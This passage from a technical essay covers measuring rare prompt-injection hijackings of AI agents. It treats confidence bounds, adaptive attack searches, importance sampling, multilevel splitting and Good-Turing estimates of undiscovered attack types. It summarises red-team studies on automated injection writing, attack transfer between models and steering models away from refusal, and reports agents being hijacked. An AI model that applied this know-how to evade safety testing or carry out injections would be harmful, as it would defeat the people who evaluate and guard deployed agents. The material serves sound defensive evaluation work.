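If a second search also fails, and its result is independent of the first, the chance falls to 9%. Nasr and colleagues found that results varied greatly from run to run, so restarting the search probably helps. But if both searches failed because the software cannot produce the necessary kind of attack, the chance stays at 24%. Even the 31% is optimistic for a well-defended agent, since it comes from scenarios that human attackers broke.

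Efficiency also depends on who or what is searching. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used the same search procedure with two attacker models to find injections that work across many tasks. Against GPT-5, injections written by GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 0.4% of runs, while those written by GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7%. A laboratory that had only the weaker attacker could have concluded that the target was nearly immune. For the same reason, an efficiency measured with this year's attacker model may be too low for next year's.

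### Assuming that attackers stay the same

If future attackers behave like those in the test, their attempts come from the same population, and the binomial bounds apply again. The Arena results give this assumption some support. For each model, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so three weeks of learning did not steadily raise the success rate.

Several models were exceptions, with a steeper rise somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants found an effective approach and reused it. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The most widely successful group of attacks consisted of 63 nearly identical texts, all from one person, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Without that person, several models might have looked safer.

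The human competition run by Nasr and colleagues shows how unstable such rates can be. Participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same scenario with and without a filter that detects injections. They succeeded on 9.3% of submissions without the filter and 23.8% with it. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to make the model easier to hijack. It is more likely that different people attacked the two versions, or that participants had learned from one before they tried the other.

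The assumption is most reasonable over short periods and for attackers who reuse well-known texts, and least reasonable for an attacker who is willing to spend weeks on a particular victim. A new publication can also change the population quickly, because it makes one person's discovery available to everyone.

### How a search distorts the counts

Adaptive attempts are not independent draws from a population, because a search may use hundreds of queries to try small changes to one unpromising idea. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Entering 800 failures into the binomial formula would therefore greatly exaggerate how many different attacks the agent had resisted.

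Stopping at the first success causes another error. Suppose every attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the first success comes on attempt N, the observed rate is 1/N. A lucky first attempt gives 100%, and such results pull up the average. Over many tests, the average of 1/N is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p) = 4.7%,

almost five times the true rate.

Pooling attempts from different scenarios can cause the opposite error, an underestimate. Suppose attempts succeed half the time in one scenario and never in another, and the tester stops each scenario at the first success or after 64 attempts. The tester will make about two attempts in the first scenario and 64 in the second, and record one success in 66 attempts, or 1.5%. Averaged across the two scenarios, the chance of success on a single attempt is 25%. The pooled rate is lower because the tester stops early in the easy scenario, so nearly all the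 attempts come from the hard one.

BrowseSafe-Adapt reports the share of scenarios broken within the attempt budget, which doesn't have this problem because attempts after the first success could not change that share. A single success still doesn't show whether the injection would work against the next victim.

The best-scoring candidate also tends to look better than it is, as in the earlier example of picking the luckiest of 200 injections. Automated judges can make this worse, because a search may find injections that fool the judge instead of the agent. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a language model scored the candidates during the search. Of the attacks on GPT-5 that it rated as successful, only 29.4% had achieved the attacker's goal according to AgentDojo's programs. Nasr and colleagues also saw a search earn high scores without a real attack,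 and they checked every reported success by hand.

### Fresh runs, new scenarios and flexible stopping

An injection may come out best in a search partly by luck, so its success rate should be measured on new runs after it has been chosen. Wu and Lim saved the best version found after 0, 8, 16 and 24 revisions, then ran each one five more times. They counted a case as hijacked only if the model chose the attacker's action in at least three of the five runs. During the search, the average of the highest probabilities that the model gave to the attacker's action rose from 4.3% to 8.4%. In the new runs, the number of hijacked cases rose from 9 (1.8%) to 18 (3.5%). The search helped the attacker, but far less than the searches against the agents in BrowseSafe-Adapt did.

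Rerunning an injection in the same scenario can't show whether it will work in others, so the tester needs scenarios that the search never used. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* developed injections on office, banking and team chat tasks, then tried them on travel tasks. They worked almost as well on the travel tasks against the small open model Qwen3-4B. Against GPT-5, they succeeded on some of the other three kinds of task but never on the travel tasks. Testing without the travel tasks would have made these injections look more general than they were.

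Testers also need a valid rule for when to stop. Suppose a company wants to show that an agent's hijacking rate is below 1%. It plans 299 attempts, which is enough if none succeeds. If one does succeed, it extends the test to 473 attempts, and after a second success to 628. Each total would be enough for a 95% upper bound of 1% if the company had chosen it in advance. But extending the test gives an agent with a true rate of exactly 1% three chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 9.3%.

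A *confidence sequence* avoids this problem. It gives a new interval after every attempt, and in at least 95% of experiments all of the intervals contain the true rate. The tester can therefore look at the results at any time and stop for any reason. The intervals are wider than those for a test of fixed size. After five successes in 720 attempts, an exact two-sided 95% interval for a test of fixed size has an upper limit of 1.6%. The upper limit is 2.7% with one common type of confidence sequence, which compares each possible rate with an average over all rates.

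The one-sided bound for zero successes needs no correction for repeated checking. If a run of failures is long enough to make the bound too low, every longer run begins with it, so checking again adds no new chance of error. The correction becomes necessary if the tester continues after an attack succeeds. Some confidence sequences also allow the chance of success to change as the attacker learns, but they then bound the average chance over the attempts so far, not the chance of success for the best attack still to come.

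### Whether adaptive tests overstate the risk

The usual objection to these tests is that they give attackers too much help. BrowseSafe-Adapt resets the agent to the same starting point before each attempt and shows the attacker what went wrong. In the Arena, most models ran without reasoning first, and the organizers asked providers to switch off their filters. A real attacker who plants text on a web page may never learn whether an agent read it. *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that a realistic attacker can't observe how the deployed agent performs, and must develop injections on substitute models and tasks before using them on the target.

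*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in June 2026, provides evidence that such transfer is difficult. The researchers optimized injections against Qwen3-4B, kept those that worked, and ran them on other models. These injections succeeded in 22% to 36% of runs against larger models from the same family, but in under 2% against GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate against a model from another company was 7.7%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker who can practice only on a small open model may therefore gain little from it.

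The experiment tested transfer for only one kind of attack, in which an optimization program adjusts individual tokens. The resulting text often looks like nonsense and depends on details of the model used to produce it. Attacks written in ordinary language may transfer better. In the Arena, injections that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. But none of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker open model, worked on Opus 4.5.

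An attacker can also transfer a search method to new targets. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write injections against one frontier model and found that the trained model could also attack other frontier models it had not encountered in training. Such an attacker can write new text for each target instead of reusing old text.

Successful searches often needed few attempts, which weakens the complaint about unlimited attempts. Among searches that succeeded, Nasr and colleagues report a median of 13 to 46 queries to the first success against Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defense, and 38 to 110 against GPT-5 Mini. An attacker who had to send each query to a real victim might well be noticed before succeeding, but one who practices in private on the same product avoids that risk.

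## Simulating rare hijackings with importance sampling and splitting

Counting hijackings in ordinary runs is too slow to measure a rate of one in a million. Engineers who estimate how often a structure will collapse face the same problem and use simulation methods that make the failure more common, then correct for the change. Since 2024, researchers have tried two families of these methods, importance sampling and multilevel splitting, on language models. With these methods, a few thousand runs can replace millions, provided the tester can specify the probabilities of whatever varies between runs.

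### Why plain sampling fails

Let μ be the hijacking rate. In n independent runs, the expected number of hijackings is n × μ, and when μ is small, the standard error of the observed rate is about 1/√(n × μ) of the true rate. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 hijackings, or

n = 100/μ runs.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same rule, under which estimating a rate of one in a million takes 100 million runs. At a hypothetical price of ten cents a run, the test would cost $10 million.

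Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when the rate is far below 1/n, a test of n samples almost always records no occurrences, so it can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 10 billion from one that is 10 billion times smaller.

### Importance sampling

Let y stand for a complete run, p(y) for the probability that the agent produces it, and h(y) for the success check, which is 1 for a hijacking and 0 otherwise. The hijacking rate is

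μ = the sum of p(y) × h(y) over all possible runs.

Now take a second distribution, q, under which hijackings are more common. Statisticians call it the *proposal*. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = the sum of q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y).

To estimate the hijacking rate, the tester draws N runs from q, gives each hijacking the weight p(y)/q(y), adds up the weights and divides by N. The estimate is unbiased if q gives some probability to every hijacking that the original agent could produce.

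As an invented example, suppose an agent reads an injected email and leaks a file only if it does three things: it opens an attachment, takes a line in it for the user's request, and sends the file. Each has a probability of 1 in 100, whatever happened before, so μ is one in a million. The tester alters the agent so that each happens half the time. One altered run in eight then ends in a hijacking, and every hijacking has the weight

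(0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008.

A set of 1,000 altered runs will produce about 125 hijackings, so the estimate is 125 × 0.000008/1,000, or one in a million. Its relative standard error is about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 140 million runs to be as precise.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If c is the share of altered runs that end in a hijacking, and D measures how unevenly the proposal has raised the probabilities of different hijackings, then

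squared relative error = [(1 − c)/c + D/c] / N.

In the example, c is 1/8 and D is zero because all the weights are equal. This gives 7/1,000, whose square root is an error of 8.4%. The ideal proposal would produce only hijackings, in the same proportions as the original agent. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single run would give the exact answer, but building this proposal requires already knowing μ.

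### When the proposal misses a route

Suppose the agent can also leak the file in one step, by forwarding the whole email thread with the file attached, and that it does this with a probability of 4 in a million. The true rate is then 5 in a million. The tester doesn't know about this route, and the altered agent happens to take it only once in a million runs.

A test of 1,000 altered runs has a 99.9% chance of missing the second route. When it does, the estimate is the same as before, about one in a million with an error of 8%, although the true rate is five times as high. In the other 0.1% of tests, the second route appears, almost always once and with a weight of 4, and the estimate jumps to about 0.4%, which is 800 times the true rate. The method is still unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the common underestimates.

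The true standard error in this case is about 25 times the rate, but the standard error estimated from the data is only 8% of the rate. Yang and colleagues explain that the estimate is too low because the runs with the largest weights contribute most to the error and are also the least likely to be sampled. Testers often check the weights by computing an effective sample size from them, but this check can miss the same problem because it uses only the runs that were sampled.

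As a precaution, the tester can draw some runs from the unaltered agent. If 100 of the 1,000 runs come from it, and the tester calculates the weights for the mixture, no weight can exceed 10. Those 100 runs would also probably have revealed any missed route with a probability above 3%, but this is only the 3/n bound for 100 plain runs. Importance sampling can give an estimate of one in a million from 1,000 runs, but it can't give an upper confidence bound anywhere near that low unless the tester has a separate reason to think that the proposal covers every important route.

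### Tuning the proposal with the cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* picks a proposal from a family with adjustable settings. It looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The method has four steps:

1. Draw runs from a starting proposal.
2. Keep the hijackings, and weight each by its probability under the original agent divided by its probability under the starting proposal.
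3. Choose the settings that maximize the sum of weight × log q(y) over these hijackings. These are the settings under which the weighted hijackings are most likely.
4. Draw new runs with the chosen settings and use them for the estimate.

In the invented example, the settings are the probabilities of the three actions. Every hijacking by the first route contains all three actions, so step 3 raises their probabilities to 1, which is ideal for that route. But if the second route didn't appear in step 1, step 3 doesn't account for it, and the agent always takes the first route. The estimate is biased because the proposal gives zero probability to a hijacking that can happen.

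Step 3 also fails if the starting proposal produces no hijackings. In that case, the tester usually scores each run by how close it came to a hijacking, fits the settings to the best-scoring runs, and draws new runs with those settings. The tester repeats this with a higher score threshold each time until hijackings appear.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* doesn't alter the agent. It saves the runs that have made progress towards a hijacking and restarts them many times. The tester defines a series of levels that lead up to the hijacking, and the rate becomes a product of larger probabilities:

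μ = Pr(level 1) × Pr(level 2 given level 1) × … × Pr(level 6 given level 5).

For an agent that leaks a file, the levels might be opening the email, including the injected request in its plan, searching for the file, opening it, drafting a message to the attacker, and sending it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start 1,000 runs, and stop each one when it reaches level 1 or ends without reaching it.
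2. Save the complete state of the runs that reached level 1. If one in ten did, there are about 100.
3. Pick 1,000 starting points from the saved states at random, with repeats, and continue each with fresh randomness until it reaches level 2 or ends.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to level 6, which is the hijacking, and multiply the six observed shares.

If one run in ten passes at each of the six levels, the product of the six shares is one in a million, and the test has used 6,000 runs, most of them partial. Each share has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. These errors add up to 0.054, so the relative error of the product is about 23%. Plain sampling needs about 18.5 million runs for the same precision. Reducing the error to 10% takes 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in all, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

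The 23% is an ideal figure because it treats the runs at each level as independent. In practice, about ten runs continue from each saved state and share its history. If only a few of the saved states can lead to a hijacking, the error will be larger.

A variant called subset simulation works on random inputs, so it doesn't require restarting a run in the middle. It keeps the highest-scoring inputs, makes many small changes to them, and rejects any change that lowers the score below the current threshold.

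Both versions need a score of progress towards the event. The perfect score would be the chance that a run will end in a hijacking, given everything that has happened so far. At the start of a run, that chance is μ, so calculating it would already solve the problem. Testers therefore have to use a substitute, which can miss a route to hijacking just as a proposal can. For example, if the agent can jump from the first step straight to the hijacking with a probability of 4 in a million, the first 1,000 runs have a 0.4% chance of including such a jump. If they don't include one, the estimate covers only the gradual route.

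However, an unbiased estimate that is never negative has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times the true rate, so we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least a twentieth of the estimate. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for splitting that holds at every level, even if the tester stops early, as long as the estimate at each level isn't too high on average. This gives a lower bound on the risk, as a successful search for attacks does, but a safety claim needs an upper bound.

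### Results for single tokens in very small models

Wu and Hilton tested these ideas on models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random input text and asked how often a model would choose a particular next token. The rates ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. To learn the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 calls to the model.

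Two of Wu and Hilton's methods were importance samplers that searched for inputs on which the target token scored highly. Two others fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and extended its tail. The importance samplers were more accurate, and both kinds did better than plain sampling. They note that any method of finding inputs that cause a failure can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the weights. However, when the search finds nothing, the estimate is zero. They give the example of the SHA-256 hash function, where an estimate of zero would be badly wrong because nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to work out.

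Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which also removed estimates of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that testers won't know the true rates in practice. They scored unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark and added a splitting method. It works on the model's activations just before the output and measures progress by how far the target token scores above the highest-scoring other token.

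Without the adjustment, the importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The better of the two extrapolation methods gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was the least biased, but its errors varied more from token to token than the extrapolation method's. Across the methods, errors varied between tokens by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. When the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, the extrapolation method scored better than splitting, so it may be the better choice for a safety decision even though it is less accurate.

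Parulekar and Liu call their results diagnostic evidence rather than certification. Some activations the sampler visits may not correspond to any real text. The lowest reference rates are also uncertain, because a rate of one in a billion is estimated from about four occurrences.

### Results for complete answers

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once.

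The proposal distribution comes from the same model with a vector added to its activations to make refusals less likely. The cross-entropy method set three parameters: the strength of the vector, the number of tokens the altered model writes before the original takes over, and how much of the original model's probabilities to mix into the altered model's. The estimates agreed with those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000.

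That agreement is weak evidence for the smallest rates. At 1 in 10,000, the reference estimate is based on about one harmful answer, and the exact 95% interval for one success in 10,000 runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests for which the reference sample contained no harmful answers. The lowest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, are therefore unconfirmed. A paraphrase of that request had an estimated rate of 0.15%. An attacker can reword an injection just as easily, so a tiny rate for one wording gives little reassurance about other wordings with the same meaning.

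*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that physicists developed for simulating molecules. The tester starts N texts, each with a weight of 1/N, and pauses them at regular intervals. At each pause, the software sorts the partial texts into groups. It copies texts in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones so that every group has about the same number, then divides each group's total weight equally among its members. The estimated probability of the event is the total weight of the finished texts in which it occurs. This estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups, but poor grouping makes it vary more between runs.

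One test estimated how often a model with 33 million parameters would give a children's story a toxic continuation. The estimated rate from about a million plain samples was 12.4 per million. The table shows the results of three ways of grouping, with 14,336 samples per test.

| How the software grouped partial stories | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation between tests, per million | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
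|---|---|---|---|
| By internal activations at first, later by toxicity score | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.16 |
| By toxicity score throughout | 18.6 | 47.9 | 0.38 |
| At random | 21.4 | 70.0 | 0.18 |

Using the toxicity score to measure progress throughout was worse than plain sampling. The first few words of a story poorly predict how it will end, so the software copied the wrong texts. The best grouping in the table only doubled the efficiency. Its average was close to the reference, but a single test would often be wrong by more than the rate itself.

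Liu and colleagues also ran jailbreak tests on Llama 3.1 8B. In three categories of harmful request, with true rates of 0.25% to 3.8%, their average estimates were off by 14% to 26%. Angell and colleagues' method was off by 31% to 129%. An older method from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which learns to guide partial texts towards the event, was off by 54% to 100%. Plain sampling can measure rates this high, so the comparison gives little evidence about how accurate the methods are at rates near one in a million.

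Testers sometimes revise a success check after a test. Liu and colleagues made a similar change in another experiment, lowering the toxicity threshold after collecting the samples, which raised the true rate from 44 to 289 per million. When they reused the old samples, the two methods with specialized proposals gave estimates 58% and 61% too low, because the proposals had concentrated on the narrower event. The weighted ensemble's estimates were off by 1% to 14%. A proposal tuned to completed bank transfers could fail in the same way if the tester later decided to count partial ones.

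Yang and colleagues have checked estimates at the lowest rates for events in complete outputs. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model trained to produce the event more often without moving too far from the original. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with independent reference values for rates as low as one in a billion. For one family of events, with rates between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included.

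Precision was modest. For GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. A true rate of 1 in 100 million could therefore be estimated as 1 in 6 million or 1 in 1.6 billion. That is still far more informative than 128 plain samples with no occurrences.

The training doesn't require examples of the event, so it can be used when nobody has seen one. It needs a signal that the model can optimize smoothly, and Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition for the event. For an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes data, the signal could be the probability of the delete command. For a hijacking, it could be the probability of the tool call that the attacker wants. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, instead bias the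 sampling of texts towards rare values of a score. Yang and colleagues tried that approach on their own events, and it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Searching an agent's possible runs

None of these experiments involved an agent with tools. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does study agents, using a method called BOA that searches through possible runs rather than sampling them. BOA builds a tree in which the model's text alternates with the environment's responses. Within each turn, it first explores a variety of openings, then concentrates on branches that look unsafe. It can handle environments that contain an injection.

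BOA considers only runs that are likely enough. The user chooses a fraction, ε, and the search drops any run whose probability is below ε times that of a typical run of the same length. The *safety score* is

S = total probability of the safe runs above the cutoff / total probability of all runs above the cutoff.

A score of 1 after a complete search would mean that no run above the cutoff is unsafe. The hijacking rate could still be ε or higher, because an agent can carry out the same harmful action after thousands of differently worded plans. Each complete run may fall below the cutoff even though their combined probability is substantial.

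The experiments used 72 prompts and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and allowed ten minutes per prompt. For these experiments, Lin and colleagues describe the score as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labels safe. Because the search favors unsafe branches, this fraction will understate the agent's safety unless each run is weighted by its probability. BOA can find an unsafe run that a single test would miss and give its probability, but it doesn't yet provide a validated estimate of a rate near one in a million.

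### Which probabilities a tester knows

Importance sampling requires the probability of each run under both the original and the altered process, while splitting requires only the ability to draw runs from the original process and restart or modify them. For both methods, the tester must be able to specify the original process.

For a fixed injection in a fixed scenario, the random process is the agent's choice of tokens. The environment doesn't complicate importance sampling, because its responses to the same actions are equally likely whether or not the agent is altered, so their probabilities cancel in the ratio p(y)/q(y). This method estimates p(a, s), the success rate of one injection run many times. It could show whether a fix has lowered that rate to 1 in 1,000 or to 1 in a million, whereas 300 plain runs would probably record no hijackings in either case.

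Knowing p(a, s) precisely for many injections doesn't show that the average over all injections is small. Suppose a tester draws 72 independent pairs of injection and scenario and establishes, without error, that every pair has a rate below one in a million. By the same calculation as for the auto mode evaluation, the injection could still succeed every time in up to 4.1% of the pairs in the population, so the upper bound on the average rate is still about 4.1%. This uncertainty comes from which pairs the tester happened to draw, and simulating the agent's random choices more precisely doesn't reduce it.

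To reduce that as well, the tester needs a known distribution of injections. A language model can provide one, because each injection it writes has a known probability, G(a). The tester can then alter this model as well as the agent, and the weight becomes the product of two ratios, one for the injection and one for the run. In principle, this method could estimate an average rate of one in a million over all the injections the model might write.

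However, the estimate would apply only to that writer, and another writer could give a very different one. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice can matter for a harmless failure, replies that repeat themselves or run past 20,000 tokens. They generated random prompts with the help of a small model and used subset simulation to estimate how often the failure occurred. Replacing the small model changed the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. They call their probabilities controlled reference measures and say that these don't estimate how common the behavior is in actual use.

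Wang and colleagues make their assumption about attackers explicit by estimating the jailbreak rate for a population of users in which a fraction η is adversarial. For η of at least 1 in 1,000, the average error was 2.6%, although the reference rates used to measure it had 95% intervals of about ±28%. The tester has to supply both η and the attackers' prompts. If the true η is ten times higher than assumed, there will be about ten times as many successful attacks as estimated, and running more simulations won't reveal the error.

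The distribution of injections that real attackers use is unknown, so the numerator of the weight p/q is unknown too. A search may find an injection that works every time, but its contribution to the average rate depends on how often attackers use it. If that could be anything from 1 in 1,000 attacks to 1 in a billion, the contribution is uncertain by a factor of a million.

### Practical obstacles

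Even for a fixed injection, an outside tester usually can't calculate the weights for a closed model, because that requires the probability of every token the agent produced, including its hidden reasoning. Building the proposal as Angell and colleagues do also requires the model's internal activations. Developers have all of this for their own models. Outsiders can use the method of Eshra and colleagues, which needs only the model's replies. With 3,700 calls, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, exceeds 20,000 tokens on about 1 in 3,000 of their random prompts. Plain sampling with the same number of calls would have produced about one such reply. They checked their method against plain sampling only in a few cases with higher rates, and they claim accuracy only in that range.

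Importance sampling becomes less reliable on long runs, even when the tester knows every probability. A run's weight is the product of one factor per token, so small differences from 1 accumulate. Suppose each factor typically differs from 1 by about 5%, independently of the others. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve, the effective sample size shrinks as follows.

| Tokens written by the altered agent | Effective share of the sample |
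|---|---|
| 100 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 70 billion |

An agent can easily write 10,000 tokens in one task. Angell and colleagues limit the problem by letting the original model finish each answer, so each token it writes contributes a factor of 1 to the importance weight. A tester could similarly alter the agent only at the step where it reads the injection, but would then probably miss hijackings that depend on unusual choices later in the run. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations with several turns, but haven't tested the extension.

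Splitting has no weights of this kind, but the tester must be able to copy a run partway through, including the state of every tool. This is feasible in a simulated workplace. Jia and colleagues, for example, restarted recorded AgentDojo runs from the point where the agent read the injection. With live websites and real accounts, the tester can't make a hundred copies of an inbox halfway through a task, or take back a message the agent has already sent. The tester could instead repeat the same actions from the beginning, but this works only if the environment responds identically each time. BOA's calculation assumes this, treating the environment's responses as fixed once the agent has chosen its tool calls.

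A score of progress is also harder to define for a hijacking than for a toxic story. Scoring runs by whether the agent mentions the injected request in its reasoning can mislead, because agents often mention an injection in order to reject it. A splitting test with this score would make many copies of the runs in which the agent is most alert to the injection, and could neglect those in which it follows the injection without comment. Counting steps towards the attacker's goal works poorly for hijackings that a single tool call can complete, because the run shows no progress until that call.

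Wang and colleagues suggest a correction for an imperfect score. Let A be the event that the score is above some threshold and T the true event. Then

Pr(T) = Pr(A) × precision / recall,

where precision is the share of A that is really T, and recall is the share of T that falls in A. The formula is exact, but someone has to measure recall on labeled examples of T. If all the known hijackings follow one route, the measured recall may be close to 100% although the score misses another route entirely.

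A developer can test for such gaps by planting one. For example, they could train a copy of the agent to leak a file through an unusual sequence of actions at a known rate of 1 in 10,000, then ask a separate team to estimate the total rate without telling them about the sequence. If the team's estimate misses it, the proposal or the score isn't broad enough. If they find it, that is some evidence that the method works, but only for routes that resemble the planted one.

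## What reliability statistics says about flaws not yet found

A simulation can miss a route to hijacking that nobody thought to include. Statisticians and reliability engineers have methods for drawing inferences about undiscovered flaws from past test results. Good-Turing estimation estimates the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new type. Effort-to-breach analysis measures how much work an attacker needs to succeed. Conservative Bayesian inference finds the most cautious conclusion consistent with the test results and a partly specified prior belief.

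### The chance that the next success is of a new type

Suppose testers have recorded 500 successful attacks and sorted them into types, and 12 of those types occur only once. Take one success out of the record and check whether its type still appears among the other 499. It does, unless that success was the only one of its type. If the testers repeat this for every success, the type disappears in 12 of the 500 cases. The estimated chance that the next success will be of a new type is therefore

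12/500 = 2.4%.

The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next success is of a new type is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of successes so far. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of all successes, the chance that the first n successes don't include it and the next one does is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. Adding this up over all types gives U(n), the chance that the next success is of a new type. The expected value of f₁ is the sum of n × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1) over all types, so the average value of f₁/n is U(n − 1), which is very slightly more than U(n).

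The derivation assumes that the successes are independent draws from a fixed population, but it doesn't require knowing how many types exist or how common they are. The standard error is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of types seen twice. If six types occurred twice, the standard error is 1 percentage point, and the true chance is probably between 0.5% and 4.3%.

The 2.4% is a share of successes, not of all attempts. If the 500 successes came from 100,000 attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds with an unrecorded type is 12/100,000, or 0.012%. Blocking every recorded type without creating new weaknesses would therefore reduce the estimated success rate from 0.5% to 0.012%. A test with no successes has no types to count, so the tester has to use the zero-success bound instead.

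### Counting program paths as species

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Because crashes are rare, Böhme counted the different paths that inputs took through the program's code, much as an ecologist counts species in a forest. Böhme traces the estimate to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code.

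One experiment tested libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had not crashed, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million. Böhme treats these figures as upper bounds on the chance that the next input causes a crash, because a crash would count as a new species.

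If the inputs were independent draws from a fixed population, the zero-success bound for 63.6 million inputs without a crash would be about 1 in 21 million, roughly 150 times lower than the Good-Turing figure. The count of paths instead shows whether the test is still finding new behavior. A tester could do the same for an agent by counting sequences of tool calls, including those from failed attacks. If 60 sequences each occurred exactly once in 720 attempts, the next attempt would have about an 8% chance of producing a new one, which would suggest that the test had not yet explored the agent's behavior thoroughly.

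The number of undiscovered species is harder to estimate than their total probability. A standard formula for the number is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. Twelve hours into a week-long fuzzing run, it gave an estimate of about 1,400 undiscovered paths, but the fuzzer found only 448 more in the rest of the week.

### Correcting for a search that learns

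Many fuzzers save any input that reaches new code and make small changes to it, so nearby paths become more likely as the search goes on and the population being sampled is no longer fixed. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo test, Böhme's extrapolation predicted that the fuzzer would have run 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk that remains after a greybox fuzzing search. An engineer who waits until the estimate falls below an acceptable level may stop the test orders of magnitude too early. The chance of finding a particular error rises during the search, but the estimate also counts earlier attempts, when that chance was lower. The paper introduces two new classes of estimator to correct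 for this. An adaptive attacker who writes injections causes the same problem, so f₁/n from an adaptive test may be too low.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an error in the opposite direction, which happens when one input reaches many new parts of a program at once. In their example, the hundredth run enters an unexplored region and raises the number of parts seen once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 runs gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one part seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method reduced the median error to a fifth.

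This correction matters for injections because one text can combine several strategies. If one unusual injection contains four strategies that appear nowhere else, the tester should count it once, not four times.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

A large collection of successful attacks may contain only a few types. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each of which trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it for successes. Both attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B on the same 560 tasks. PISmith hijacked the model at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer did so on 33.39% of the tasks and collected 4,282 successful injections.

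The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the model to resist injections, one on each collection, and tested both with three unfamiliar attack methods. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of cases and the other copy in 27.5%.

The percentages make the difference look more certain than it is. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) points out that the difference is 19 against 11 out of 40 tasks, all chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. Zorz and colleagues made three more comparisons, using another model or another training method. In two of them, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks was hijacked on one or two more tasks, and in the third it was hijacked on one fewer. These results don't establish that a larger collection of attacks makes an agent weaker,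 but they give no sign that the extra attacks helped.

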